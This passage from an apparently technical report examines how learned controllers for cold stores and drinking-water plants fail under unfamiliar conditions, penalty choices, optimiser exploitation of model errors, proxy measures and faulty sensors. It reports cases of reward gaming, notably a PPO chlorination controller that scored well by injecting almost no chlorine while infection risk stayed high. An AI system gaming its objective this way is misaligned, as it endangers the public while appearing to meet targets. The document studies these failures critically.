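A heatwave also gives the controller inputs that were not in its training data. The condenser releases heat less easily into hot air, so the plant loses capacity just as its load rises. Once the compressors reach full power, changing the setpoints won't help, and the cold store depends on the cooling it has already built up. *Active Reinforcement Learning for Robust Building Control* (2023) notes that building controllers are usually trained on normal weather and often fail in extreme weather.

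When ice builds up on an evaporator coil, the same compressor command removes less heat from the room. Bitzer (2024), a maker of refrigeration equipment, showed ice building up on an evaporator after one of its fans was switched off with defrosting disabled. A controller trained on clean coils may command more cooling when the plant needs a defrost.

A refrigerant leak reduces cooling capacity more gradually. The compressors can make up for it by running longer, so the room may stay cold until the first hot day.

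After a warm delivery, the air in the cold room may return to its setpoint while the middle of each pallet is still too warm. If the training records contain only properly chilled deliveries, the controller will have learned that the food is cold whenever the air is.

Most published tests under such conditions concern software that diagnoses faults but does not control the plant, though they still show how a fitted model copes with unfamiliar conditions. Soltani, Sørensen and colleagues (2022), in *Fault detection and diagnosis in refrigeration systems using machine learning algorithms*, simulated a cold room with twenty possible faults, including blocked or broken components and faulty sensors. They trained several classifiers to tell the faults apart using 14 measurements. A support vector machine (SVM) looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between classes. Linear discriminant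 analysis (LDA) combines the measurements into a few new ones that separate the classes well.

| Method | Accuracy, familiar conditions | Accuracy, new condition | False alarms, new condition | Accuracy, new condition, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 95% |
| LDA | 99.8% | 52% | 100% | 66% |
| LDA, then SVM | 96.6% | 57% | 100% | 69% |

The false-alarm column gives the share of healthy readings that the software classed as faulty. The new condition was an ordinary mild day, with a room setpoint of 4 °C, a heat load of 13 kW and an outdoor temperature of 17 °C. The software trained on the first training set classed nearly every healthy reading as faulty, because that set had not varied the outdoor temperature. The setpoint and load were within the training ranges.

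Retraining with outdoor temperatures from 10 to 30 °C improved the results a great deal and cut false alarms to between 0 and 4%. However, the team also dropped two or three inputs that had reduced accuracy, so the wider data may not explain all of the improvement. If they chose those inputs by their effect on the same test condition, the 95% figure is also somewhat inflated.

In an earlier test on a real laboratory refrigeration system, Soltani, Kjaer Soerensen and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise a failed evaporator fan (*Robustness analysis of PCA-SVM model used for fault detection*, 2021). The classifiers were almost always right under familiar conditions. The team then added a slow disturbance to the data to imitate a compressor switching on and off. The accuracy of two versions fell to 50–61%, little better than guessing between two answers. Accuracy stayed at 85–96% for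 a version that first used principal component analysis to compress the 14 measurements into two. But on the harder task of the 2022 simulations, which had twenty faults, the same combination of methods was only 55% accurate even under familiar conditions.

*Learning-Based Precool Algorithms for Exploiting Foodstuff as Thermal Energy Reserve* (Vinther, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2015) tests a learned controller in hot weather, though only in a simulation of a supermarket over a year with weather from Phoenix, Arizona. Each midnight, the algorithm checked whether the refrigerant valves had been open almost all the time during the past day, a sign that the system had run out of capacity. If they had, it cooled the food for longer before the next day's peak, and otherwise for less time. Without the algorithm, food passed 5 °C on five days in one display case and on four in another. The algorithm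 kept food from passing 5 °C all year and raised the energy bill by 1.2%, compared with 4.2% for extra cooling all year round.

Vinther and colleagues' precooling method depends on one day resembling the next. With their settings, a day at full capacity adds only a quarter of the maximum precooling time, so the food would get little extra cooling before the first day of a sudden heatwave. They state that the algorithm does not guarantee that temperatures will stay within the limits, and their simulation left out defrosting.

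Researchers who want to run harder tests have little data. A standard set of chiller experiments covers seven faults at four levels of severity. To mimic a leak, for example, the experimenters reduced the refrigerant by 10, 20, 30 and 40%, according to *Time Series Analysis in Compressor-Based Machines* (2024). *FrostByte Description*, which documents a newer set from an ammonia plant of about 100 kW, says the older set had been the only public source in the area. Recordings like these can test a fault detector, but they cannot show what would have happened under different commands from a controller. Simulators can, if they are realistic enough. EDRC's *Safe reinforcement learning for demand-response scheduling of industrial refrigeration* describes learned scheduling for cold stores that its developers had tested only in simplified simulations with artificial data.

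### Detecting a shift

One way to notice a shift is to measure how far the current readings are from the training data. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance $D$:

$$D^2=(x-m)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-m)$$

Here $x$ is the list of current readings and commands, $m$ is their average in the training data, and $\Sigma$ describes how much they vary and how they move together. In the dosing example, a dose of 20 mg/l and a raw turbidity of 50 NTU both occur in the records, so separate range checks would accept both. But they never occur together, so $D$ would be large if the check includes the proposed dose as well as the sensor readings.

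Distance checks miss changes that leave the readings looking normal, such as the early stage of a refrigerant leak. They can also raise too many alarms. At Drayton Valley, 185 sensors gave readings that varied, and with that many, at least one reading is likely to be unusual at any moment, perhaps because somebody has just cleaned the sensor.

Disagreement within an ensemble, which Luo and colleagues used as a safety margin, can also serve as an alarm. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, uses one network and repeats each prediction with a different random part of the network switched off. *Augmenting Monte Carlo Dropout Classification Models with Unsupervised Learning Tasks* (2019) applies it to chiller faults that were absent from the training data. But ten dose-only models trained on the two kinds of day in the dosing example would all predict that coagulant makes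 water cloudier, so their shared error would not raise an alarm. An ensemble's predictions for a leaking refrigeration plant would also agree as long as the inputs resembled the training data.

Tracking the prediction errors can reveal a changed plant response. The residual $e_t$ is the measured value minus the predicted one. A cumulative sum adds up small residuals that keep pointing the same way:

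$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+e_t-k)$$

The allowance $k$ keeps ordinary noise from building up in the sum $S_t$, and the software raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. Suppose a leak makes a room 0.3 °C warmer than predicted every hour, with $k=0.1$ and $h=1.0$. The sum grows by 0.2 an hour and passes the threshold in the sixth hour. An alarm triggered only by a single error of at least 0.5 °C would not detect this leak.

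Residuals can also miss faults. If the local controllers compensate for a fault, the room temperature stays as predicted and its residual stays near zero. In 2022 simulations by Soltani and colleagues, some faults caused no visible change in steady operation because the condenser fan or compressor compensated. The software should therefore also track the effort needed to keep the room cold, such as compressor power. Residuals also show a problem only after it has happened, and a mistake in coagulant dosing may take half an hour to show. If nobody measures the temperature inside a pallet, there is no residual for it.

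Finally, an alarm does not identify the cause, which operators need to know because a leak needs a repair and a heatwave needs extra cooling in advance. *Beyond Control* (2019) describes a learned temperature model for detecting refrigerant leaks in shops. The model raised leak alarms when managers or technicians had shut the cooling down for building or repair work. With real leaks, ice and dripping water were visible before any pattern appeared in the temperature data. Wibowo and colleagues consider it an open research problem to find an unknown source of shift from the data alone.

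### Freezing the controller or letting it learn

A controller could keep learning if conditions keep changing. *A Relearning Approach to Reinforcement Learning for Control of Smart Buildings* (2020) argues for this because a controller trained on past experience cannot adapt to abrupt changes in weather, stuck valves or failed pumps.

Janjua and colleagues compared a predictor that was frozen after training with one that kept learning. Both predicted the incoming water's temperature and the membrane pressure over about the next 1,000 seconds. The researchers trained them on data from 1 to 23 November 2022, used 24 to 30 November to choose the learning rates, and then replayed one in ten of the readings from 1 to 7 December in order. Both predictors started far from the right values. The one that updated after every reading soon came close to them and stayed close for the rest of the week,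 while the frozen one did not. A frozen predictor did well in an easier test, with four days of training followed by one day of use.

The December result is a set of curves without error figures, so the size of the benefit is unclear. The frozen predictor had also trained on only 23 days of data and might have done better with a full year. But more data would probably not remove the need to adapt. Coblin and colleagues trained predictors on six months of data from Drayton Valley and found that the slowest-learning ones got worse as the gap between training and use grew from a week to three months. Neither experiment used its predictions to control anything, so a wrong prediction did no harm while the software was learning from it.

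Showing that a controller is safe is much harder if it keeps learning than if it is fixed. The network that Janjua and colleagues describe has 722,945 adjustable weights, and one reading every ten seconds would update it 60,480 times in a week. By 7 December, the software in use was no longer the version they had validated in November. If such a network controlled the dose, the plant would need evidence that no plausible series of readings could train it to dose dangerously.

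There are several ways in which learning could make a controller worse:

- **Forgetting:** A network that updates through months of clear winter water may lose what it learned about the thaw. Liu's agent, which learned to stop dosing in winter, shows what a controller could bring into the spring.
- **Accepting a fault as normal:** If the predictor adapts to a slow refrigerant leak, its residuals shrink and the alarm stays silent. Engineers can avoid this by keeping a frozen copy for comparison.
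- **Learning from bad data:** Soltani and colleagues prefer to train fault detectors offline, partly so that they do not learn from wrongly labelled readings.
- **Losing the ability to learn:** Long training on changing data can make a neural network worse at learning anything new. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) points out that reinforcement learning itself keeps changing both the network's inputs and its learning targets.

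Even if the controller is frozen, the safety evidence eventually becomes outdated because the plant changes. Lademann and colleagues warn that gradual wear, new components or new energy prices may repeatedly require engineers to adapt the simulator, search again for good training settings and retrain the controller. Test results from a plant with a new membrane are weak evidence of how the same controller will perform two years later.

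One compromise is to retrain in batches and check each new version before it takes over, as Luo and colleagues did in their cooling trials. For a water plant, the checks could include every thaw and storm in the records, so that a version trained on recent clear water cannot take over if it can no longer treat muddy water. Janjua and colleagues think daily retraining may be enough for buildings but note that river water can change within a day.

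Another approach is to limit what the algorithm can change. The algorithm of Vinther and colleagues adjusts only two numbers for each display case: the precooling time (zero to 226 minutes in one of the cases) and the time of day when precooling should end. Engineers can test the extremes and several combinations in between before installing the algorithm, which they can't do for a controller with 722,945 weights.

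For chemical dosing, the evidence supports letting the prediction model adapt, at least while it only advises an operator. It does not yet support letting the rule that sets the dose update itself on a working plant. Releasing tested versions of that rule is safer, but a storm can change conditions between releases. The plant then has to detect the change in time and hand control to a fallback controller or an operator.

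## When savings are bought with safety margin

A controller can predict the plant correctly and still make it less safe. Keeping a cold room at 4 °C when the law allows 8 °C uses more electricity, and the extra cold has no visible benefit until a compressor fails or somebody leaves a door open. Making water clearer than the rules require likewise uses more coagulant. When designers tell the controller to cut costs while staying within the limits, it will usually run the plant close to a limit.

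### A cold store that runs near its limit

In the cold-store model of Chen and colleagues, stored cooling ("thermal inventory") is zero when every room is exactly at its temperature limit. Holding any reserve above zero takes energy. With a perfect forecast of the heat load and compressors that were equally efficient at every level of output, the plan that used the least energy would keep every room at its limit all day.

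Uncertainty about the heat load and the compressors' minimum running times keep the inventory somewhat higher. Chen and colleagues compare three policies for a store with two compressors. All three run the more efficient compressor at full capacity all the time, and start the other when the inventory falls below

$$\theta=\frac{q_{\max}-q_1}{\rho}$$

$q_{\max}$ is the largest heat load that can arrive in one minute, $q_1$ is the most heat the first compressor can remove in that minute, and $\rho$ is the fraction of stored cooling that remains after it. If $q_{\max}$ were 5 kWh, $q_1$ 3 kWh and $\rho$ 0.99, the threshold would be about 2.02 kWh, just enough stored cooling to cover one minute of the heaviest load with the second compressor off.

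The policies differ in what the second compressor does during its minimum hour of running. The full-load policy runs it at full capacity throughout. The partial-load policy starts it gently and moves to full capacity near the end of the hour, so that less of the stored cooling leaks away before the store needs it. The near-optimal policy behaves much like the partial-load one. Chen and colleagues tested all three on 10,000 simulated days, with these average results:

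| Policy | Daily energy, no loss | Daily energy, 1% lost per minute | Daily energy, 5% lost per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal | 4,560 kWh | 5,804 kWh | 6,772 kWh |
| Partial-load | 4,633 kWh | 5,860 kWh | 6,897 kWh |
| Full-load | 4,633 kWh | 6,006 kWh | 8,463 kWh |

With a loss of 1% per minute, the full-load policy uses 3.5% more energy than the near-optimal one. In a six-hour example, it also builds up a larger reserve of cooling. An owner might think that reserve is well worth the extra energy in case a compressor fails, but it is valued in the model only for meeting the expected heat load. With a loss of 5% per minute, the full-load policy uses 25% more energy, which is a much stronger reason to give up the reserve.

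The model also treats all the rooms as one. Suppose two equal rooms each need 10 kWh of cooling to become one degree colder. If one is 2 °C below its limit and the other is 1 °C above, the total inventory is 20 − 10 = 10 kWh, which meets the constraint even though the food in the second room is too warm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not cover how the evaporators divide the cooling among the rooms.

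The policies keep the total at or above zero for any sequence of heat loads up to $q_{\max}$, provided the compressors work. But the estimate of $q_{\max}$ comes from one month of data, which may not include a heatwave or an unusually warm delivery. The facility also did not measure incoming heat directly, so Chen and colleagues used the heat that the evaporators absorbed. If heat ever came in faster than the evaporators could remove it, this method would underestimate the load during those hours, which matter most for estimating $q_{\max}$.

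### Putting a price on a warm room

Chen and colleagues give a warm room an infinite cost, but many designers use a finite penalty. Suppose a warmer setpoint saves £2 of electricity an hour and raises the chance of a temperature excursion in any hour from 0.1% to 0.5%. If the designer charges the controller a penalty $P$ for each excursion, the warmer setpoint adds $0.004P$ to the expected hourly cost. The controller will choose it whenever

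$$0.004P<2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad P<£500$$

Over a year of 8,760 hours, the warmer setpoint saves £17,520 and raises the expected number of excursions from about 9 to about 44. If each excursion costs £5,000 in discarded food, the 35 extra ones cost about £175,000. A controller with a penalty of £400 per excursion would still choose the warmer setpoint.

The break-even penalty also changes with conditions. If the price of electricity doubles, the saving rises to £4 and the break-even penalty to £1,000, so a penalty of £600 no longer keeps the room cold. Similarly, if an optimistic model predicts that the warmer setpoint raises the risk only to 0.2%, the controller will choose that setpoint at any penalty below £2,000. In both cases the store becomes less safe although nobody has changed the penalty.

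Designers can also choose a penalty that stops growing too soon. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for the cooling valves in a hotel. The controller gets no reward for using less energy than a target, because it could then earn reward by closing the valve while the rooms became uncomfortable. Its penalty for discomfort stops growing once a room is 2 °C away from its target. A hotel might accept this, but in a cold store the controller would have no incentive to stop a room that was already 2 °C too warm from warming further. The hotel controller has so far run only in shadow mode, in which the software records its commands without carrying them out.

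Sometimes no penalty gives the result the owner wants. Suppose a store has three possible setpoints:

| Setpoint | Electricity per hour | Chance of an excursion per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | £10 | 0.1% |
| Middle | £9 | 0.3% |
| Warm | £6 | 0.5% |

If the owner accepts a risk of at most 0.3%, the middle setpoint is the cheapest acceptable choice, but no penalty gives it the lowest total cost. The warm setpoint has the lowest total cost with any penalty below £1,000, and the cold one does with any penalty above £1,000. At exactly £1,000, both cost £11 and the middle one costs £12. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, prove that the same problem occurs in a simple one-variable case, and argue that it can also occur when training a neural network with a fixed penalty. They add that lowering a penalty can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit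 is a visible decision that others can challenge.

### Limits, priorities and rare events

Ramirez and colleagues recommend stating the limit itself and letting the software adjust the weight of the penalty during training:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\eta\,(g-u)\bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the quantity to be limited, $u$ is the limit, $\lambda$ is the weight and $\eta$ sets how quickly the weight changes. The weight grows while $g$ is above the limit and shrinks while $g$ is below it. In a small classification task with a required level of 70%, none of 20 fixed penalties got within one percentage point of the target. The adjustable weight did so for 15 of 20 values of $\eta$. Ramirez and colleagues accept that a fixed penalty suits a mere preference, which in a cold store might be to limit compressor wear. They also warn that a network can meet a limit on its training data and break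 it on new data.

A planner can instead reject every action it predicts will break a limit, though this protects the food only if the prediction is right. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes another option, removing a requirement from the reward and enforcing it outside the learning agent.

Designers can also rank the requirements. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, the agent controls the water flow through four chillers serving nine university buildings. At each step, its reward depends only on the most important constraint it is breaking. The cooling supplied must match demand, and the temperature of the returning water must stay within its range. Electricity use ranks last, and the agent can earn a positive reward only after meeting those two requirements. The designers therefore do not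 need to decide how much electricity saved would offset a broken limit within a single step.

Over a two-month evaluation, the learned controller used 66.5 MWh, 28% less than the 92.4 MWh used under the existing rules. It also ran the chillers below their minimum load more often than the rules did, though only briefly and when demand was very low. The designers had treated the minimum load as a lower-ranked "soft" constraint. Even the "hard" constraints worked only through the reward, which the agent adds up over many steps. If breaking one loses 100 points in one step but gains an extra point in each of the next 150 steps, the agent still ends up with a higher total reward. That might be acceptable for a chiller, but in water treatment a week of savings should not be able to offset a few hours of poor disinfection.

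Another approach is to limit the probability of a bad outcome. A chance constraint for chilled food could be

$$\Pr(T_{\max}>8\ ^\circ\text{C})\le\delta$$

where $T_{\max}$ is the highest food temperature in an hour. With $\delta=0.2\%$, the warm setpoint in the first example would be unacceptable however much it saved. But $\delta$ has to be very small if the controller runs continuously. A limit of 0.1% an hour still allows about nine bad hours a year, and one bad hour in ten years would require about 0.001%.

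A chance constraint also doesn't account for how severe an excursion is. Two controllers might each let food get too warm in 1% of hours, one reaching 8.2 °C and the other 15 °C. Engineers can address this by limiting the average temperature over the worst 1% of hours, a measure called conditional value at risk. However, both methods depend on predicting rare events, for which a plant has the least data.

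### Searching for savings also finds errors

An optimising controller usually compares many actions before choosing one. Suppose it considers 1,000 actions that would each leave a room 0.5 °C above its limit, and its prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.25 °C. An action looks safe if the controller underestimates the resulting temperature by at least 0.5 °C, or two standard deviations. This happens 2.28% of the time, so about 23 of the 1,000 look safe. Keeping a room warmer usually takes less electricity, so a search for the lowest cost will tend to prefer these actions to ones that really are safe.

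A safety margin of one standard deviation, like the one Luo and colleagues used, helps a good deal. The prediction then has to be at least 0.75 °C too low, which leaves about one unsafe action. But there is still a 74% chance that at least one gets through, and a larger search needs a wider margin:

| Margin added to the prediction | Unsafe actions accepted out of 1,000 | Unsafe actions accepted out of 100,000 |
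|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 2,275 |
| 0.25 °C (one standard deviation) | 1 | 135 |
| 0.50 °C (two standard deviations) | 0.03 | 3 |

In practice, similar actions tend to have similar prediction errors, so 100,000 small variations present fewer than 100,000 independent chances of a mistake. But one shared error can make a whole group of unsafe actions look safe.

*Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) points out that an optimiser can systematically exploit small errors in a learned constraint. It proposes a margin based on conformal prediction, which uses data kept back from training to estimate how large the model's errors usually are. *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used simulations of two chemical plants and a water network to test whether a margin of this general kind protects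 the decisions an optimiser actually chooses. In the water network, the optimiser designed the pipes and had to keep enough pressure at every junction.

The margin was set to cover the model's error for about 90% of randomly chosen inputs, and it did. But it only reduced the share of the optimiser's water-network designs that failed the pressure requirement from 51% to 49%. In a further test on the chemical plants, the margin covered only 17% of the optimiser's choices in the worst run. In almost every run, it covered the optimiser's choices less often than random points equally close to the limit, so the loss of coverage came mainly from the optimiser's search rather than from a model that was poor everywhere near the limit.

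Thind and colleagues propose testing a margin on the decisions the optimiser returns. They ran 300 new problems for each margin and accepted it only if at most 19 of the resulting decisions broke the limit. Passing this test is strong statistical evidence that the margin's true failure rate is no higher than 12%. They then tried 22 accepted and eight rejected margins on further problems. The accepted margins failed in at most 5% of cases, and the rejected ones in 13–20%.

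A failure rate of 12% would be far too high for drinking water, and a lower target needs more tests. The guarantee also applies only to problems like those in the test and to the same optimiser. Still, the results give engineers good reason to distrust a dosing model they have checked only on random historical records, because the controller will concentrate on the doses that look cheapest, including those that look better than they are because the model is wrong.

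### When the measured quantity is only a stand-in

Even perfect predictions do not ensure safety if the controller predicts the wrong quantity. Plants often measure a convenient quantity instead of the one that affects people's health. The measured quantity may be a good enough proxy under the operators' usual settings but become unreliable when software changes those settings to achieve savings.

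Traditional refrigeration control uses air temperature as a stand-in for food temperature, as Cai, Risum and Thybo point out in *Dynamic Heat Transfer Model of Refrigerated Foodstuff*. One sensor may not represent the air in the whole room. *Evaluation of Low-Cost Smartphone-Based Infrared Cameras* reports that air temperature in a walk-in cooler differed with height and fluctuated constantly, and that the lettuces had colder surfaces than the cantaloupes. If a controller lets the air at its sensor warm to the limit, food elsewhere could therefore exceed that limit.

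*Revisiting Key Performance Indicators That Evaluate Food Safety Management Systems* warns that averages can also mislead, because a short warm period may affect microbial growth without changing the average much. For example, 23 hours at 4 °C and one hour at 14 °C average about 4.4 °C, below the 5 °C setting that the UK government advises. A controller that only has to meet a daily average could save electricity by turning the compressors off during the most expensive hour.

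Treatment plants use turbidity as a proxy for germs, and it has failed as one even in plants with no learned controller. The CDC reports that every waterborne outbreak of *Cryptosporidium* infection detected in the United States from 1984 to 1993 occurred where the utility met state and federal water standards. *Paired city Cryptosporidium serosurvey in the southwest USA* (Frost) describes an outbreak in Las Vegas where investigators found no deficiencies at the treatment plant. The treated water never exceeded 0.17 NTU between December 1993 and April 1994, so it would also have met the 0.3 NTU limit that US rules introduced later.

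Turbidity is still a useful measure despite these outbreaks, because poor filtration makes both cloudy water and infection more likely. The concern is a controller whose objective does not reward keeping turbidity below the limit. Suppose operators normally keep filtered water at 0.05 NTU. A cost-minimising controller with a limit of 0.3 NTU might reduce the coagulant until the water reaches 0.29 NTU. The water would still comply but be nearly six times as cloudy, and no instrument would show how many more parasites were getting through.

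Chlorine residual measures the disinfectant in the water now, but it is a poor guide to the by-products that form later in the pipes. *Disinfectant Control in Drinking Water Networks* (2024) describes a controller, tested in simulation, that minimises the cost of chlorine while keeping the residual between 0.2 and 4 mg/l and trihalomethanes, a group of by-products, below 0.08 mg/l. In one simulated tank, ignoring how chemicals spread along slow-moving water hardly changed the predicted chlorine but could substantially change the predicted trihalomethanes. A model that is accurate enough for the residual can therefore still fail to predict a breach of the by-product limit.

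Pipe corrosion takes even longer to appear. Aluminium and iron coagulants make water more acidic, and a change in acidity can cause old pipes to release more metal over weeks or months. A controller that optimizes only a few hours ahead cannot learn this effect, so engineers have to set a separate limit on acidity or another measure of corrosiveness.

### A chlorine controller that scores well and protects poorly

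The chlorination study by Monsia and colleagues gives a clear example of a stand-in failing, because its training objectives left out infection risk. Water entered the simulated pipes with 0.4–0.6 mg/l of chlorine, and the target range at the sensors was 0.2–0.4 mg/l. The simulator occasionally added germs or organic matter, and the controller could not directly sense where or when.

The team used NSGA-II instead of fixing a weight for each objective. In NSGA-II, one controller counts as better than another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The controllers that no other controller beats form a Pareto front, from which people can choose a trade-off. In the main version, the team introduced the objectives in stages. Evolution began with staying in the target range and keeping concentrations even across the network, and the team then added smooth dosing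 and finally low chlorine use.

The team compared one representative controller from the front with constant and random dosing, with controllers evolved in other ways, and with a standard reinforcement-learning method called PPO. The test was a three-day scenario that none of the controllers had trained on. Lower numbers are better in every column:

| Controller | Range violations | Chlorine used | Infection risk |
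|---|---|---|---|
| Constant dose, 0.3 mg/l | 0.114 | 1,296 | 5.160 |
| Constant dose, 250 mg/l | 0.840 | 1,080,000 | 3.612 |
| Random dose, 0–10,000 mg/l | 16.673 | 21,650,000 | 0.106 |
| PPO | 0.114 | 3,637 | 5.160 |
| Evolved, one combined score | 0.113 | 3,456 | 5.160 |
| Evolved, all objectives at once | 0.401 | 750,000 | 5.160 |
| Evolved, objectives in stages | 0.463 | 484,300 | 3.627 |

PPO and the controller evolved on one combined score learned to inject almost no chlorine. Chlorine levels still stayed close to the target range, largely because the incoming water already contained chlorine. Both controllers would have looked excellent if judged only by chlorine readings and cost, but they were no better at preventing infection than a tiny constant dose.

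The order of the objectives had a similar effect. Of the five orders the team tried, the one that started with the target range and low chlorine use gave the best result on all four training objectives. It also gave the worst infection risk, 5.14 compared with 3.63 for the main version.

Controllers kept drifting towards almost no chlorine, so the researchers had already made the score count each milligram below the range five times as heavily as a milligram above it. Even so, a network with no chlorine at any sensor, and therefore no disinfectant, received the same penalty as one with 1.4 mg/l at every sensor, which is well below the US maximum of 4.0 mg/l.

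Cognizant's *Smarter Chlorination* (2026), a summary from the company whose AI lab took part in the study, describes the method as keeping chlorine at safe levels while reducing cost. Whether the results support this depends on which constant dose the staged controller is compared with. It matched the infection risk of the constant 250 mg/l dose with 55% less chlorine and 45% fewer range violations. Compared with the constant 0.3 mg/l dose, it reduced infection risk by 30% but had about four times as many violations and used far more chlorine. These results come from one representative controller in one three-day scenario, which is too little evidence for choosing a dosing policy.

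### Saving energy without giving up the margin

Better control can reduce waste and risk at the same time. If food temperature is normally distributed around a setpoint of 5 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the food is above 8 °C about 0.13% of the time. A controller that halves the standard deviation makes temperatures above 8 °C almost impossible at the same setpoint.

The smaller variation also lets the owner save electricity by raising the setpoint to 6.5 °C, which brings the chance of exceeding 8 °C in normal operation back to 0.13%. But if all the compressors fail and the food warms by 1 °C an hour, staff have an hour and a half to respond instead of three hours. A cost-minimising controller whose only limit is the 0.13% will choose the warmer setpoint, because its model of normal variation does not include the failure.

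Simulations provide some evidence that plants can save energy and keep a reserve. Chen and colleagues replayed one day of heat loads estimated from the real facility, assuming that 1% of the stored cooling was lost each minute. Their three policies used 10–15% less energy than an approximate minimum for running without stored cooling, although storing cooling meant keeping the rooms below their temperature limits. The reserve was temporary, though. Under each policy, it fell to the threshold before the second compressor restarted.

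In *Disinfectant Control in Drinking Water Networks*, a version of the controller with the by-product limit injected less chlorine than a version without it and kept the residual within its range. The version with the limit also weighted the injection points differently, so the limit was not the only cause of the improvement.

Some existing margins may be larger than necessary. *FROSTEQ* (Lukasse, Westra and colleagues) describes a project running from 2025 to 2029 that will test whether frozen food can safely be stored at warmer or more variable temperatures than the usual −18 °C. GCCA's *Cold Chain Baseline Monitoring Protocol* (2025) proposes recording air and product temperatures in frozen-food chains because too little is known about either. Such evidence could justify a warmer limit, but a controller's energy savings cannot.

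Until such evidence exists, an owner can protect the margin by building it into the controller's limit. A controller that must keep chilled food below 5 °C will tend to run just below 5 °C, which leaves three degrees before the legal limit of 8 °C. The cost of the margin is then visible on the electricity bill, and reducing the margin requires a deliberate decision to raise the controller's limit.

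## When the sensors are wrong

A controller can only keep the sensor reading within a limit, and whether the water or food also stays within it depends on the sensor's accuracy. The closer a plant runs to its limit, the smaller the sensor error that can push it over. For example, if a turbidity meter reads 20% low and operators hold filtered water at a displayed 0.05 NTU, the true value is about 0.06 NTU, still well below the US limit of 0.3 NTU. If a cost-minimising controller runs the same plant at a displayed 0.29 NTU, the true value is about 0.36 NTU, which exceeds the limit.

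### What a false reading does to a closed loop

In a closed loop, the reading determines the command, and the command changes what the sensor measures next. If the true value is $x$, a simple faulty sensor reports

$$y = g\,x + b$$

where the gain $g$ should be 1 and the bias $b$ should be 0. A controller with integral action keeps adjusting the equipment until the reading equals the setpoint $r$. The true value therefore settles at

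$$x=\frac{r-b}{g}$$

If a chlorine analyser reads 20% low, $g$ is 0.8, so a controller holding the reading at 1.0 mg/l delivers 1.25 mg/l. The display stays at 1.0, and the only visible sign is that the dosing pump uses more chemical than before.

Other faults in the same analyser have different effects:

| Fault | What the analyser shows | True chlorine, setpoint 1.0 mg/l |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.2 mg/l too little | 1.2 mg/l |
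| Wrong gain | 20% too little | 1.25 mg/l |
| Drift | 0.01 mg/l less each day | 1.3 mg/l after 30 days |
| Stuck low | Always 0.4 mg/l | Rises until the pump reaches its limit |
| Stuck at the setpoint | Always 1.0 mg/l | Changes with the water, because the dose no longer responds |
| Dropout, recorded as zero | 0 mg/l | Rises until the pump reaches its limit |

With the reading stuck at 0.4 mg/l, the error stays at 0.6 mg/l however much chlorine the pump adds, so the integral term keeps growing. If that error raises the pump speed by 1% of its maximum every minute, a pump that starts at 30% reaches full speed in 70 minutes. From then on, the pump's capacity determines the overdose. A reading stuck above the setpoint slows the pump until it stops adding chlorine.

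Luca, Simon-Várhelyi and colleagues (2025), in *Fault detection and diagnosis of the wastewater nitrate and nitrite sensors*, added sensor faults to a simulation of a Romanian wastewater plant. A conventional controller there adjusts a recycling flow to hold nitrate and nitrite at 0.01 mg/l. Each fault ran for 20 days, after 139 days without faults. One fault made the sensor read 0.0098 mg/l too low. If the controller brought that reading back to its setpoint, the true concentration would be 0.0198 mg/l, almost double the setpoint. In another run, the sensor froze at exactly 0.01 mg/l, so the controller had no error to correct.

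Fouling can change a sensor's gain, bias and speed of response together, and whether it raises or lowers the reading depends on the instrument. Liu explains that a turbidity meter measures the light that particles scatter, while the pilot's organic-carbon sensor measures how much ultraviolet light passes through the water. A film that blocks light can therefore lower the turbidity reading and raise the organic-carbon reading.

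A delayed sensor reading makes a controller overshoot. Suppose chlorine is at 0.5 mg/l and the controller raises it by 0.1 mg/l every minute until the analyser shows 1.0. If water takes ten minutes to travel down the sample pipe to the analyser, the true value has reached 2.0 mg/l by then. The controller then cuts the dose, again for ten minutes too long, and the chlorine may keep swinging. A slower controller avoids this but takes longer to respond to a real change in the water.

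A sensor can be accurate but badly placed. For example, a probe hanging in the cold air leaving the evaporator may read 2 °C while the food across the room is at 6 °C. The food is within the 8 °C legal limit, so the four-degree gap may go unnoticed for years. Suppose the owner then installs an optimising controller and allows it to let the probe reading rise to the advised 5 °C. If the gap stays the same, the food warms to 9 °C, which is above the limit. The gap may also change with the fan speed and the way staff stack the pallets, so subtracting four degrees from the limit only partly fixes the problem.

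Many sensor errors do little harm. Saad Saoud (2026), in *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin*, simulated ventilation in 20 building zones for 30 days, switching extra ventilation on when carbon dioxide reached 1,000 parts per million. In 2.6% of decisions, a controller using readings with ordinary sensor errors chose differently from one using the true values. Eight times as much drift raised this to 7%, but air quality, energy use and comfort hardly changed. Replacing each reading with the median of the last three did not improve air quality, and it raised the share of differing decisions from 2.6% to 6.3%, probably because the median lags behind the latest reading.

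This is only modest reassurance for a water plant or a cold store. Even the controller with perfect information reduced the time above 1,000 parts per million from 48% to just 41%, so there was little benefit for sensor errors to reduce. The simulated drift also moved up and down at random, whereas a fouled analyser may read low for weeks.

### How learned controllers can misread a plant

A control loop with one sensor fails in a predictable direction. If the chlorine analyser reads too low, for example, the loop raises the dose. But a learned controller may combine dozens of signals, and the effect of a fault in one can depend on all the others. Engineers have to determine that effect by altering each input in turn and watching how the controller's command changes.

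In Liu's sensor survey at Drayton Valley, the pilot supplies a learned controller with 473 values, including setpoints and operating modes as well as measurements. The sensors for temperature, pressure and flow take a reading every second, but those for acidity, turbidity and organic carbon, which matter most for judging the treatment, take one every five minutes. The software repeats the last value in between, so an agent that acts every three seconds receives the same turbidity about 100 times in a row and cannot tell during that time whether the sensor is working or stuck.

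The 2021 record of incoming water temperature also has gaps around April and July and abnormal values around October, which Liu attributes to system errors, maintenance and repairs. The April gap falls near the start of the spring thaw, when data are most important for a dosing model.

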